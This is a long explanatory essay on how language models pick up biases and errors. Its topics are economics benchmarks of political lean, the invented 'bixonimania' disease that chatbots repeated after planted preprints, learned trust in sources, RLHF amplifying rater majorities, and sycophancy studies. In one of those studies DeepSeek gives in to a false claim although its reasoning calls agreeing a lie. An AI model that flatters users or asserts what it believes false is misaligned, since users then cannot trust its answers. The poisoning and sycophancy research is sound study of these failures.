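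American economists traditionally distinguish "saltwater" departments near the coasts, which are more sympathetic to government intervention, from "freshwater" departments near the Great Lakes, which trust markets more. Gürdal and Torul counted Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater, and Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater. (Hoover is in California, but its economists are known for favouring markets.) The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often five models agreed with each group than with economists in neither.

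| Model | Freshwater economists | Saltwater economists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.6 | +1.3 |

Gürdal and Torul report a significant "freshwater bias" in 13 of the 15 models. That figure compares freshwater economists with panel members outside both schools, but the table shows that models can also favour saltwater economists over those members. When Gürdal and Torul compared the two schools directly, the freshwater advantage was larger than the saltwater advantage in 10 of the 15 models.

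Voting style could explain some of this small tilt. Models that never answer "strongly agree" will have more exact matches with economists who rarely give that answer than with those who often do. The comparison adjusts for the proposition but not for each economist's voting habits.

The reasons that the models gave for their votes pointed the other way. To measure this, Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for each proposition, one for each step of the scale. A program then scored how similar in meaning a model's reason was to each sample, and converted the similarities (s) into probabilities:

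P(step k) = exp(s_k / 0.01) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.01)

The position that the reason implies is the average of the steps, weighted by these probabilities. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity. If a reason has a similarity of 0.71 to the "agree" sample and 0.70 to the "disagree" sample, "agree" gets 2.7 times the probability of "disagree".

Claude also wrote answers in the style of several real economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the more market-oriented John Cochrane of Hoover. On the 346 propositions where these two imitations were at least two steps apart, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to the imitation of Acemoglu.

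This is weak evidence about economists, since it depends on one model's impression of them and on small differences in similarity. Acemoglu votes on the real panel, so his own answers might have been a better standard. But the evidence suggests that the models don't have a general free-market outlook, despite the tilt in their votes.

### Predicting what studies found

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on findings from data rather than on polls of economists' opinions. Lee, Yun and colleagues used language models to extract 10,490 claims about cause and effect from 2,595 working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. The model being tested reads a short description of the setting, treatment and outcome, then predicts whether the study reported a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or a mixed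 result. Economists approved 86.6% of a sample of claims that had passed the automatic filters, so the answer key probably contains some mistakes.

Most of the same researchers then looked for claims on which people's politics would change their predictions. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked four models what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect for each claim, without showing the models the study's result. The models' majority answers for the two supporters differed on 1,056 claims, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of the classifications, and each approved more than 93%.

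The standard example is the effect of a minimum wage on employment. In one of EconCausal's cases, the minimum rises from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. On the market-oriented view, a restaurant hires people only if they bring in at least as much money as they are paid. Someone who brings in $4.60 an hour is worth hiring at $4.25 but not at $5.05, so employment should fall.

On the interventionist view, employment should hold steady or even rise, for instance because better-paid workers spend more and vacancies are easier to fill. Another common argument is that employers have power over wages. Suppose the restaurant pays ten workers $4.25 an hour, each worker brings in $6 an hour, and it would have to offer $4.50 to attract an eleventh. If it has to pay everyone the same, the eleventh worker costs $4.50 plus ten raises of 25 cents, or $7 an hour, so the restaurant doesn't hire. With a minimum wage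 of $5.05, the other ten already earn $5.05, so the eleventh costs only $5.05 and is worth hiring.

Both arguments are valid on their own assumptions, so data are needed to determine which effect is larger in a particular place. If a study reports a significant fall in employment, Lee and colleagues count the market expectation as correct. If it reports a significant rise, and they recorded a rise as the interventionist expectation, they count that expectation as correct. They leave the claim out of the comparison if the result matches neither expectation.

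They tested 13 closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and seven open ones.

| Claims | Closed models correct | Open models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Not contested | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| All 1,056 contested claims | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Result favoured intervention (507) | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Result favoured markets (371) | 64.1% | 51.9% |

The score for all contested claims is lower than the scores for either side because it includes the 178 claims that matched neither expectation. Judging by their scores, the closed models got only about a fifth of those right. This is consistent with the original benchmark, in which models correctly predicted "no significant effect" just 19.16% of the time. Models may have learned to expect an effect because journals, in economics as in psychology, tend to publish studies that find one. Failing to predict null results is a serious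 weakness on the minimum wage, where one of the main positions is that a moderate increase has little effect on employment.

### Is the difference a bias?

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the result favoured intervention. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did better when it favoured the market, by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points. The advantage for intervention was largest in health care, at 20.2 points, and almost absent in trade, at 1.0. It tended to be smaller in the newest models.

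Lee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a systematic lean, though they say it may not reflect ideological preference alone. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the interventionist side was right more often. Its prediction was correct for 57.7% of the 878 claims where one side was right, and the models chose it 59.5% of the time when their prediction matched either side's.

Someone who guessed at those odds without reading the question would be right on 59.5% of the claims that favoured intervention and 40.5% of those that favoured markets. This 19-point gap comes entirely from knowing roughly which side the literature supports more often. A gap in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a model leans further towards intervention than the literature does.

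The direction of the mistakes is a better guide. Lee and colleagues measured it as

bias = 100 × (mistakes towards intervention − mistakes towards markets) ÷ all mistakes

The closed models averaged +2.3, so in 1,000 mistakes, those towards intervention would outnumber those towards markets by 23. As a group, they barely lean further towards intervention than the published results. The open models averaged +7.3, and several of them clearly lean further than the published results. Individual models ranged from −10.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 to +16.9 for Qwen 3 8B.

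Lee and colleagues also checked whether the market-side claims were harder. They used GPT-5-mini to rate the difficulty of every claim, then compared 352 claims from each side with matching topics and ratings. The average gap across all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that models guess in favor of intervention, since they would still do so on the matched claims.

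For two of the open models, Lee and colleagues could see roughly when the expectation arose. After pretraining alone, Qwen 3 8B did 9.9 points better on claims that favoured intervention. After its developers trained it to follow instructions, the gap was 20.3 points. For the 14B version, the gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points. The models had therefore picked up some of this expectation during pretraining, and later training increased it.

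The models probably don't succeed mainly by remembering particular papers. On a related EconCausal task, closed models scored 4.67 points lower on papers published after their training cutoffs and open models scored 1.01 points higher, so there was no consistent drop. Three economists who tried a small sample of the questions scored lower than the closed models did on the basic prediction task.

But Lee and colleagues' EconCausal paper also found that a result from a similar study easily misleads the models. Policy advisers need economics in large part to know when a finding doesn't apply elsewhere. The researchers paired similar claims from different studies, such as the effect of insurance subsidies in rural China and in Massachusetts. When the two results differed, models got the second right 55.8% of the time without seeing the first, but only 44.3% of the time after seeing it. Showing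 them an unrelated study instead lowered the score much less. On the economists' small sample of these pairs, the economists got 47.2% right and the closed models 36.3%.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The disagreement over political lean looks sharp in the abstracts but less so in the details.

| | Gürdal and Torul | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Say how far it agrees with a proposition | Predict what a study found |
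| Standard of comparison | Economists' votes | Published results |
| Evidence of a lean | Agrees slightly more with economists at Chicago and Hoover | More often right when the result favours intervention |
| Models | 15, mostly closed | 20, including seven open Llama and Qwen models |

The tasks measure different things. Many of the panel's propositions have little to do with the size of government, so a model's answers can resemble a Chicago economist's without favouring less intervention. And someone who opposes a health programme can still correctly predict that a study found benefits from it.

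The choice of models also explains some of the difference. The Llama and Qwen models, which Gürdal and Torul didn't test, had the largest average gap in favour of intervention. But the closed models in the effects study also had a gap, so the choice of models can't explain all of the difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 have detailed results in both studies, and Claude was the more market-oriented of the two in each. On the panel, Claude had the strongest freshwater tilt of the five models with full results, while GPT-5.2 had essentially none. On published effects, Claude did 0.9 points better when the result favoured markets, and GPT-5.2 did 10.2 points better when the result favoured intervention.

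The two studies define the zero point differently. In the panel study, a neutral model agrees equally often with both schools. In the effects study, it is equally accurate on both kinds of result. Neither is political neutrality in the ordinary sense, and a model could easily fall to the right of one zero point and to the left of the other. Two models are limited evidence, but I expect a direct comparison on the same questions would remove much of the conflict.

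A third way to measure a lean is to test which economic outcomes models favor. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose between combinations of outcomes. Most gave more weight to high growth, low unemployment and low inequality than to low inflation and low public debt. These priorities are compatible with any belief about the effects of a policy. For example, someone who cares a great deal about unemployment might oppose a minimum wage because she thinks it reduces employment.

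### How far published effects are the truth

EconCausal's answer key consists of what economists published, and economists have political leanings. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) matched members of the American Economic Association to records of political donations and signed petitions. Of the 238 who had published papers and left a clear record of both kinds, all but one were consistently on the left or consistently on the right. They then trained a program to predict economists' politics from the phrases in their papers, and applied it to economists who had left no such record.

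They compared these predictions with 237 published estimates on questions such as how the minimum wage affects jobs and how unions affect productivity. Economists whom the program placed further to the right tended to publish estimates that supported less intervention.

Their example is the best tax rate for top earners, which a standard formula gives as

top rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5 × e)

where e measures how strongly top earners' taxable income responds when they can keep more of each extra dollar. If it responds strongly, high rates raise less money. The average estimate of e in this literature is 0.31, which makes the best rate 68%. Moving from the most left-leaning authors to the most right-leaning raises the predicted estimate from about 0.20 to 0.44, and the best rate falls from 77% to 60%. Left-wing and right-wing economists could agree completely on the formula and still recommend rates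 17 points apart.

Authors in this literature are, on average, left of the scale's midpoint. By the same arithmetic, an author at the midpoint would report an e of about 0.41, which gives a rate of 62% instead of 68%. If politics does shift the estimates, the shift is an error the papers share, and a benchmark made from them would count it as correct.

This might be one reason the findings favored intervention in 57.7% of the contested claims. Or interventions may have worked more often than their critics expected. We can't tell which from the published results, and midpoint economists aren't necessarily right either.

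Jelveh and colleagues say that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause. Some economists might have changed their politics because of their results, but this is less likely because the pattern persisted when the program used only the first half of each author's papers. The pattern disappeared for estimates without an obvious policy implication, such as the value of a recreational area, as one would expect if politics were involved. Among economists whose politics the researchers had observed directly, the relationship was in the same direction, but the 46 estimates were too few for a firm result.

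Economists' politics may also influence which arguments they accept. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated how strongly they agreed with 15 statements, most of them by prominent mainstream economists. Some participants saw a statement with a mainstream author's name, some saw it with the name of someone less mainstream, and others saw it with no name. One statement carried either Friedrich Hayek's name or Sigmund Freud's.

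On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average agreement with statements attributed to a mainstream name was about 3.6. Agreement was 7.3% lower when the same statements had a less mainstream name and 11.3% lower when they had no name. Afterwards, 82% of the participants said that people should judge an argument only by its content.

Considering an author's reputation can be rational if some economists are more reliable than others. But switching the attribution to a less mainstream author, who was usually further to the left, had an effect almost eight times as large among economists on the far right as among those on the far left. Differences in reliability wouldn't easily explain that gap. The statements were often broad opinions, so the experiment is better evidence of how economists react to arguments than of how they judge statistical results.

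Reactions like these can also discourage economists from studying a subject. Javdani and Chang quote a 2006 interview with David Card, who had concluded from his research that raising the minimum wage has only a minor effect on employment. Card said he had since stayed away from the subject, partly because the work "cost me a lot of friends", some of whom saw it as a betrayal of economics. A language model can't learn from the studies that economists in his position decided not to do.

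## An invented disease and the weight a model gives to sources

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Within weeks, several chatbots were describing it as real, although no expert had believed in it.

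Osmanovic Thunström explains why she invented the disease in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She taught students about language models, and few knew where the training text came from, so she wanted an example they could trace from start to finish. Her team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, which hosts research before peer review. Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, appeared on 26 April, and Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, followed on 6 May. The listed authors were also invented, and the lead author's name translates as "lying loser".

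The abstract of the second paper looks ordinary, describing a randomised trial with a statistically significant result. Further down, *Bixonimania* refers to its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in "advanced trickery". The participants' skin types run up to Z, on a scale that goes from I to VI. Three of the nine references are to earlier articles with bixonimania in their titles, which made the disease appear to have an existing literature.

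### Four documents and nothing against them

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how chatbots responded, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* also names the search engine Perplexity. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, without naming the disease, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

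These early answers probably didn't come from pretraining, because the first paper went online four days before the end of April and companies don't retrain and release a chatbot that fast. Copilot and Perplexity search the web before they answer, so they had probably found the blog posts or the paper. Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how training data works, but she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time, which is the more likely explanation for the 2024 answers.

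Either way, the claim didn't have to outnumber opposing sources. Her team had published four documents in favour of bixonimania, and nobody had published any against it. Dermatology textbooks don't list nonexistent diseases, so a program looking for evidence would have found agreement. Many minor professional beliefs are in the same position. Someone wrote them down, a few others repeated them, and nobody cared enough to check.

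A test with invented bacteria shows how models respond when nothing has been published on a subject. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and told them they could answer "NA" for any species they didn't know. Across all the models, about a third of the answers assigned the species to a category anyway. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of the time, while the small Llama 3.2 3B did so only 8%. A confident answer about an unknown disease from a model like Llama is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from a source. Gemini's answer about bixonimania is stronger evidence, because the name gives no hint of blue light.

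The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes. It found that patients with more severe cases spent more time at screens, and it described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light. It didn't mention the joke funders or made-up participants. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but she had no uncited disease to compare it with.

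In March 2026, ChatGPT's answer to a query from *Nature* described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later its answer described the condition as real. The journal that had published the dark-circles paper retracted it after *Nature* got in touch. The reason it gave was that three references were irrelevant, including one to "a fictitious disease". Preprints.org withdrew both fake papers on 10 April. By then the hoax was international news, and it soon had its own Wikipedia page. Articles explaining that bixonimania is fake now far outnumber the four documents that started the hoax, whereas few real errors are corrected so widely.

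### When the correction is in different documents

Most consensus errors face some opposition in print. Suppose a medical doctrine appears 950 times in a model's training text and its correction 50 times, always in similar contexts. The best next-word predictor will give the doctrine 95% of the probability. At a low temperature, the model will state the doctrine almost every time.

But the two claims rarely appear in similar contexts. Suppose the correction is mostly in recent guidelines:

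| Type of document | Doctrine | Correction | Share with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General articles | 940 | 10 | 1% |
| Recent guidelines | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| All documents | 950 | 50 | 5% |

The best predictor now gives different answers depending on what kind of document it seems to be continuing. If g is the probability that the text is a guideline, then

P(correction) = 0.80 × g + 0.01 × (1 − g)

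When the prompt gives no clue about the type of document, g is 5% and the model gives the correction a probability of about 5%. Once the wording of the prompt raises g above 62%, the correction becomes the more likely answer. Because the model has learned both answers, a doctor who writes in the style of a guideline could get the new advice, while a patient who asks the same thing in everyday language gets the old. This may partly explain why the chatbots that Richter and colleagues tested rejected most neuromyths when asked directly but went along with them in requests for lesson plans.

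Real networks don't keep exact counts like these, and later training changes which kind of document a chatbot's answers resemble. Still, the example shows how authority can matter in pretraining without a term for it in the training formula. A guideline's heading affects the answer because the claims that follow it tend to differ from those in other kinds of documents.

Early models had little to offset how often a claim appeared in their training text. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned more of what people commonly say. That result no longer describes current chatbots well, because preference fine-tuning has reduced such errors and newer models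 may have trained on the questions and answers, which have been online for years. TruthfulQA concerned mistakes that specialists had already corrected in print, so a better score is not evidence that a model avoids the specialists' own errors.

### Learning which sources to learn from

Besides imitating each type of document separately, a model might learn that some sources are reliable and then absorb more from them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with an open model of 2.8 billion parameters in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

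The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They then trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living (queen), and on statements of who each alias was, such as that xyz is Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, the first used only when the statement fitted the questions and answers and the second only when it didn't.

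In the next stage, the model was trained on statements about new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both sets of statements equally well. Yet it later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when they had been introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it was greater in larger models.

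The researchers' best guess at the mechanism involves the small changes that each training example makes to a model's parameters. After the first stage, the change from a statement with the reliable tag pointed in a direction more similar to the change from the matching questions and answers, so learning the statement also improved the answers. The researchers don't know exactly why the changes line up this way.

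The model may have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on aliases introduced with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

The other result matters more for consensus errors. In one version, statements with the good tag were true 95% of the time, and statements with the bad tag were false 95% of the time. In the exceptions, the questions and answers contradicted the good source and supported the bad one. On the direct test, the model still absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones. A model could likewise favor a leading journal with an excellent record over an obscure critic on the one question where the critic is right.

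The model also had no access to the truth, so a source counted as reliable if it helped predict the rest of the training text. If a profession's journals, textbooks and exam questions all contain the same mistake, each helps predict the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "common misunderstandings" could gain credibility in this way. They used only artificial data, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in a commercial model. When models answer economists' polls, their answers lean slightly toward those of Nobel laureates. This would fit learned trust, but it has simpler explanations.

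Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the related question of how much a model can store when most of its training text is junk. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information each model retained per parameter. In the main experiment, one-eighth of the text was "useful" biographies, which the model saw 100 times each. The rest described so many other people that most never appeared twice. The table compares how much useful information the models stored with and without the junk.

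| The other seven-eighths of the text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Reduction in useful facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely repeated biographies | 100 | 20-fold |
| Rarely repeated biographies | 300 | 3-fold |
| Rarely repeated biographies | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Rarely repeated biographies, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| Rarely repeated biographies, with a marker on useful text | 300 | None |
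| The same 1,000 biographies over and over | 100 | None |

The marker was a single token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge. But all the biographies were fictional, and the useful ones differed from the junk only in how often they appeared, so the models had learned which documents contained facts that would recur. By that standard, a doctrine repeated in every textbook ranks far above a correction that appeared once.

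Those experiments concern what a model absorbs in training, but a model that searches the web also has to weigh the pages it finds. In a 2024 paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Newer models may weigh pages differently, but the finding suggests that the bixonimania papers worked so well partly because they were the most relevant pages for questions about bixonimania.

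### What developers can do with the training text

Developers can remove poor documents, repeat good ones, or label documents with their source and date. The first two methods increase the share of text from sources that the developers consider good, which helps only if those sources are right. Suppose specialists wrote 100 documents on a question and other people wrote 900, and 720 of those 900 contain a false claim. Only five of the specialists' documents repeat the claim if it is a popular myth, but 95 do if it is the specialists' own error.

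| What the model trains on | Share with the claim if it is a popular myth | Share with the claim if it is the specialists' error |
|---|---|---|
| Every document once | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| Specialists' documents ten times, the rest once | 40.5% | 87.9% |
| Specialists' documents only | 5% | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever specialists hold the false belief more widely than outsiders do. The same filter that nearly eliminates the myth also removes most of the writing that disputes the specialists' doctrine. Developers can't easily avoid this by using a different filter for each kind of question, because they would have to know in advance where the specialists are wrong.

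Filters also miss some errors that they should catch. One that selects documents by style could easily have accepted the bixonimania papers, which have an abstract, tables and p-values. One that excluded preprints would still have let in Banchhor and colleagues' paper, which was in a peer-reviewed journal for 16 months before it was retracted. Checking for retractions wouldn't have removed it during those months.

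Labels are more promising for beliefs that a field has already revised. If each document in the training text starts with its date and type, the developer can later put the label of a current guideline in front of a patient's question. This raises g in the formula above even if the patient doesn't write like a doctor. Withdrawn papers could likewise be labelled "retracted". Unlike filtering, labelling keeps the old claim available to a historian or a doctor reading old records.

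Removing a claim after training is harder. Paul and colleagues mention bixonimania as something developers might want to delete. They tested unlearning on retracted papers and on 127 claims from ordinary medical papers. For the ordinary claims, one method cut OLMo's accuracy from 79% to 36% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 66% to 61% on differently worded questions about the same claims.

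None of these measures corrects an error that the best journals still publish. Filtering and repetition strengthen it, a label marks it as coming from a respected source, and nobody would think to make the model unlearn it. Developers could instead try to show the model how a source's earlier claims turned out, for example by attaching replication results to the papers they tested. If the effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found carries over to real text, a model might then learn less from the kinds of study that tend to fail replication, even when they appear in a prestigious journal. Nobody has shown that this works at scale, and it depends on someone having run the replications.

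## Training on human preferences in contested fields

After pretraining, a model can usually produce both a profession's doctrine and some of the objections to it. Preference fine-tuning changes how often it gives each. Raters who share the profession's error won't mark down answers that repeat it. If these raters are even a modest majority, their preferences can be enough to make the model repeat the error almost every time.

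### From pairs of answers to a trained model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The developer trains the pretrained model on good example answers. The result is the "original model" in what follows.
2. The original model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and raters pick the better one.
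3. The developer trains a reward model to score answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters choose one over the other.
4. The developer trains the original model further, to maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, and β sets its strength. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

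### How 70% of raters become nearly 100% of answers

Suppose answer A says that a policy reduces employment, answer B says that it doesn't, and 70% of raters prefer A. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Setting this to 0.7 gives exp(r_A − r_B) = 7/3, so the reward difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

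Training reaches its optimum when shifting a little more probability from B to A would gain exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. If p is an answer's new probability and o its original one, that means

r_A − r_B = β × [ln(p_A/o_A) − ln(p_B/o_B)]

Rearranging gives

p_A / p_B = (o_A / o_B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). If the original model gave A and B equal probability, the new odds are 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. They are 7 to 3 when β is 1, about 5.4 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about 4,800 to 1 when β is 0.1. The table also shows the odds for two other starting points.

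| β | A's share if it started at 50% | If it started at 10% | If it started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99.998% |

Lowering the chess models' temperature had the same effect on the odds. But users can often change the temperature, while the developer fixes β during training.

The middle column shows the benefit of this method, since raters who know better can make a correct answer more likely even if the original model rarely gave it. The last column shows the risk when the consensus is wrong. The writers and raters may have learned a doctrine from the same textbooks, yet the formula multiplies their odds as if the two groups provided independent evidence.

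The calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward model has learned their proportions exactly and that training reaches the optimum. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real training. Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single score for all raters, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also considers raters who each have their own hidden reward function. A group in which 70% are certain of A and 30% are certain of B produces the same votes as a group in which everyone slightly prefers A.

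Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often overfit their data, and that developers may stop training before the model reaches the optimum. If a reward model understates the raters' preference, a β below 1 may only restore the true difference. This formula doesn't describe some newer methods, such as SimPO, which use no original model, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

But splits like 70–30 are common. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% between trained raters and 23% between raters and researchers. With no penalty, even a 51% majority for A would make the model always give A. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make the model reproduce the raters' proportions, and it brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to that target. The model would then still sometimes give the minority's answer, but a patient who asked once would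 get one answer or the other by chance.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward agreement with whoever is asking, which would encourage sycophancy. That may be why chatbots accepted myths about the brain that appeared in teachers' practical requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

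*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measured this preference in public reward models. The researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several responses per question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others.

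One proposed remedy is to reduce the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This requires someone to know which beliefs are false, so it can't correct an error that the whole profession still accepts.

Raters' preference for agreeable answers may be fairly weak overall. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to compare the chosen and rejected answers in three collections of human ratings. Crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and users of the website Chatbot Arena did so by 8.6 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries, the difference was 1.5 points. Some of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena users favoured the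 more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The collections also differ in their prompts and instructions, so this contrast may not be due to the raters themselves.

Current models resist one mistaken remark better than a long argument. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who refused correction for up to 25 turns. Each of the 100 questions contained a false assumption, and the table shows how often each model ended up asserting it. The figures include the 2–8 questions on which a model failed to state the correct position at the start.

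| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek gave in on turn 12, although it wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave in. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own.

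Models appear less sycophantic in tests that put less pressure on them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's own sycophancy audit, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The audit measures unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so a model could score well and still give in under pressure.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models on 30 economic decisions. All of them gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Yet when 1,500 people made such decisions, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The chatbot still supplied useful information, and people seem to have discounted its flattery. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push the two groups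 apart, which was also a consensus error, but one that a single experiment could expose.

Participants also found a more sycophantic version slightly less useful, so commercial pressure may not make the problem worse. In a contested field, though, a sycophantic model's agreement is weak evidence that the user is right, because the model may agree with a doctor's objection to a guideline whether or not the objection is sound.

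### Political lean

Raters' politics could enter a reward model in the same way. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used three open reward models trained on human preferences to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, which GPT-3.5 had written on matching topics. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The gap was wider in the larger models, though these also differed in their training data.

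Left-leaning raters may not fully explain why reward models favor left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only on pairs of true and false answers or statements, about subjects such as school science and common misconceptions. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had removed the few political examples they found. They also tried a simple program that used only short sequences of words. Its results had no clear relation to the lean on three of the four datasets, so style probably explains little of it.

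Some left-leaning statements may be better supported by evidence, for instance on climate change. That explains less about labour unions, where the truth-trained models leaned furthest left and many disputes are about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the same models favoured right-leaning statements. Pretraining may have linked certain political positions with careful factual writing, but nobody has established the cause. The truth-trained models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5's tendencies may have influenced the statements. Still, the experiment shows that a fine-tuned model's lean need not come from its raters' politics. In economics, Lee and colleagues similarly found that two Qwen models already had part of their lean before any fine-tuning.

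Another way to measure slant is to ask readers. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in the models of seven. The raters perceived the strongest slant in models from OpenAI, followed by xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, and the weakest in models from Google.

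Since the parties agreed, partisan annoyance probably doesn't explain the whole result. But readers judge slant by where they think the middle is, and Hall acknowledges that an answer they consider neutral may be factually wrong. Training a model on such ratings would move it towards the public's idea of balance, which on a technical question could be far from the evidence.

### Does fine-tuning teach a model to hedge?

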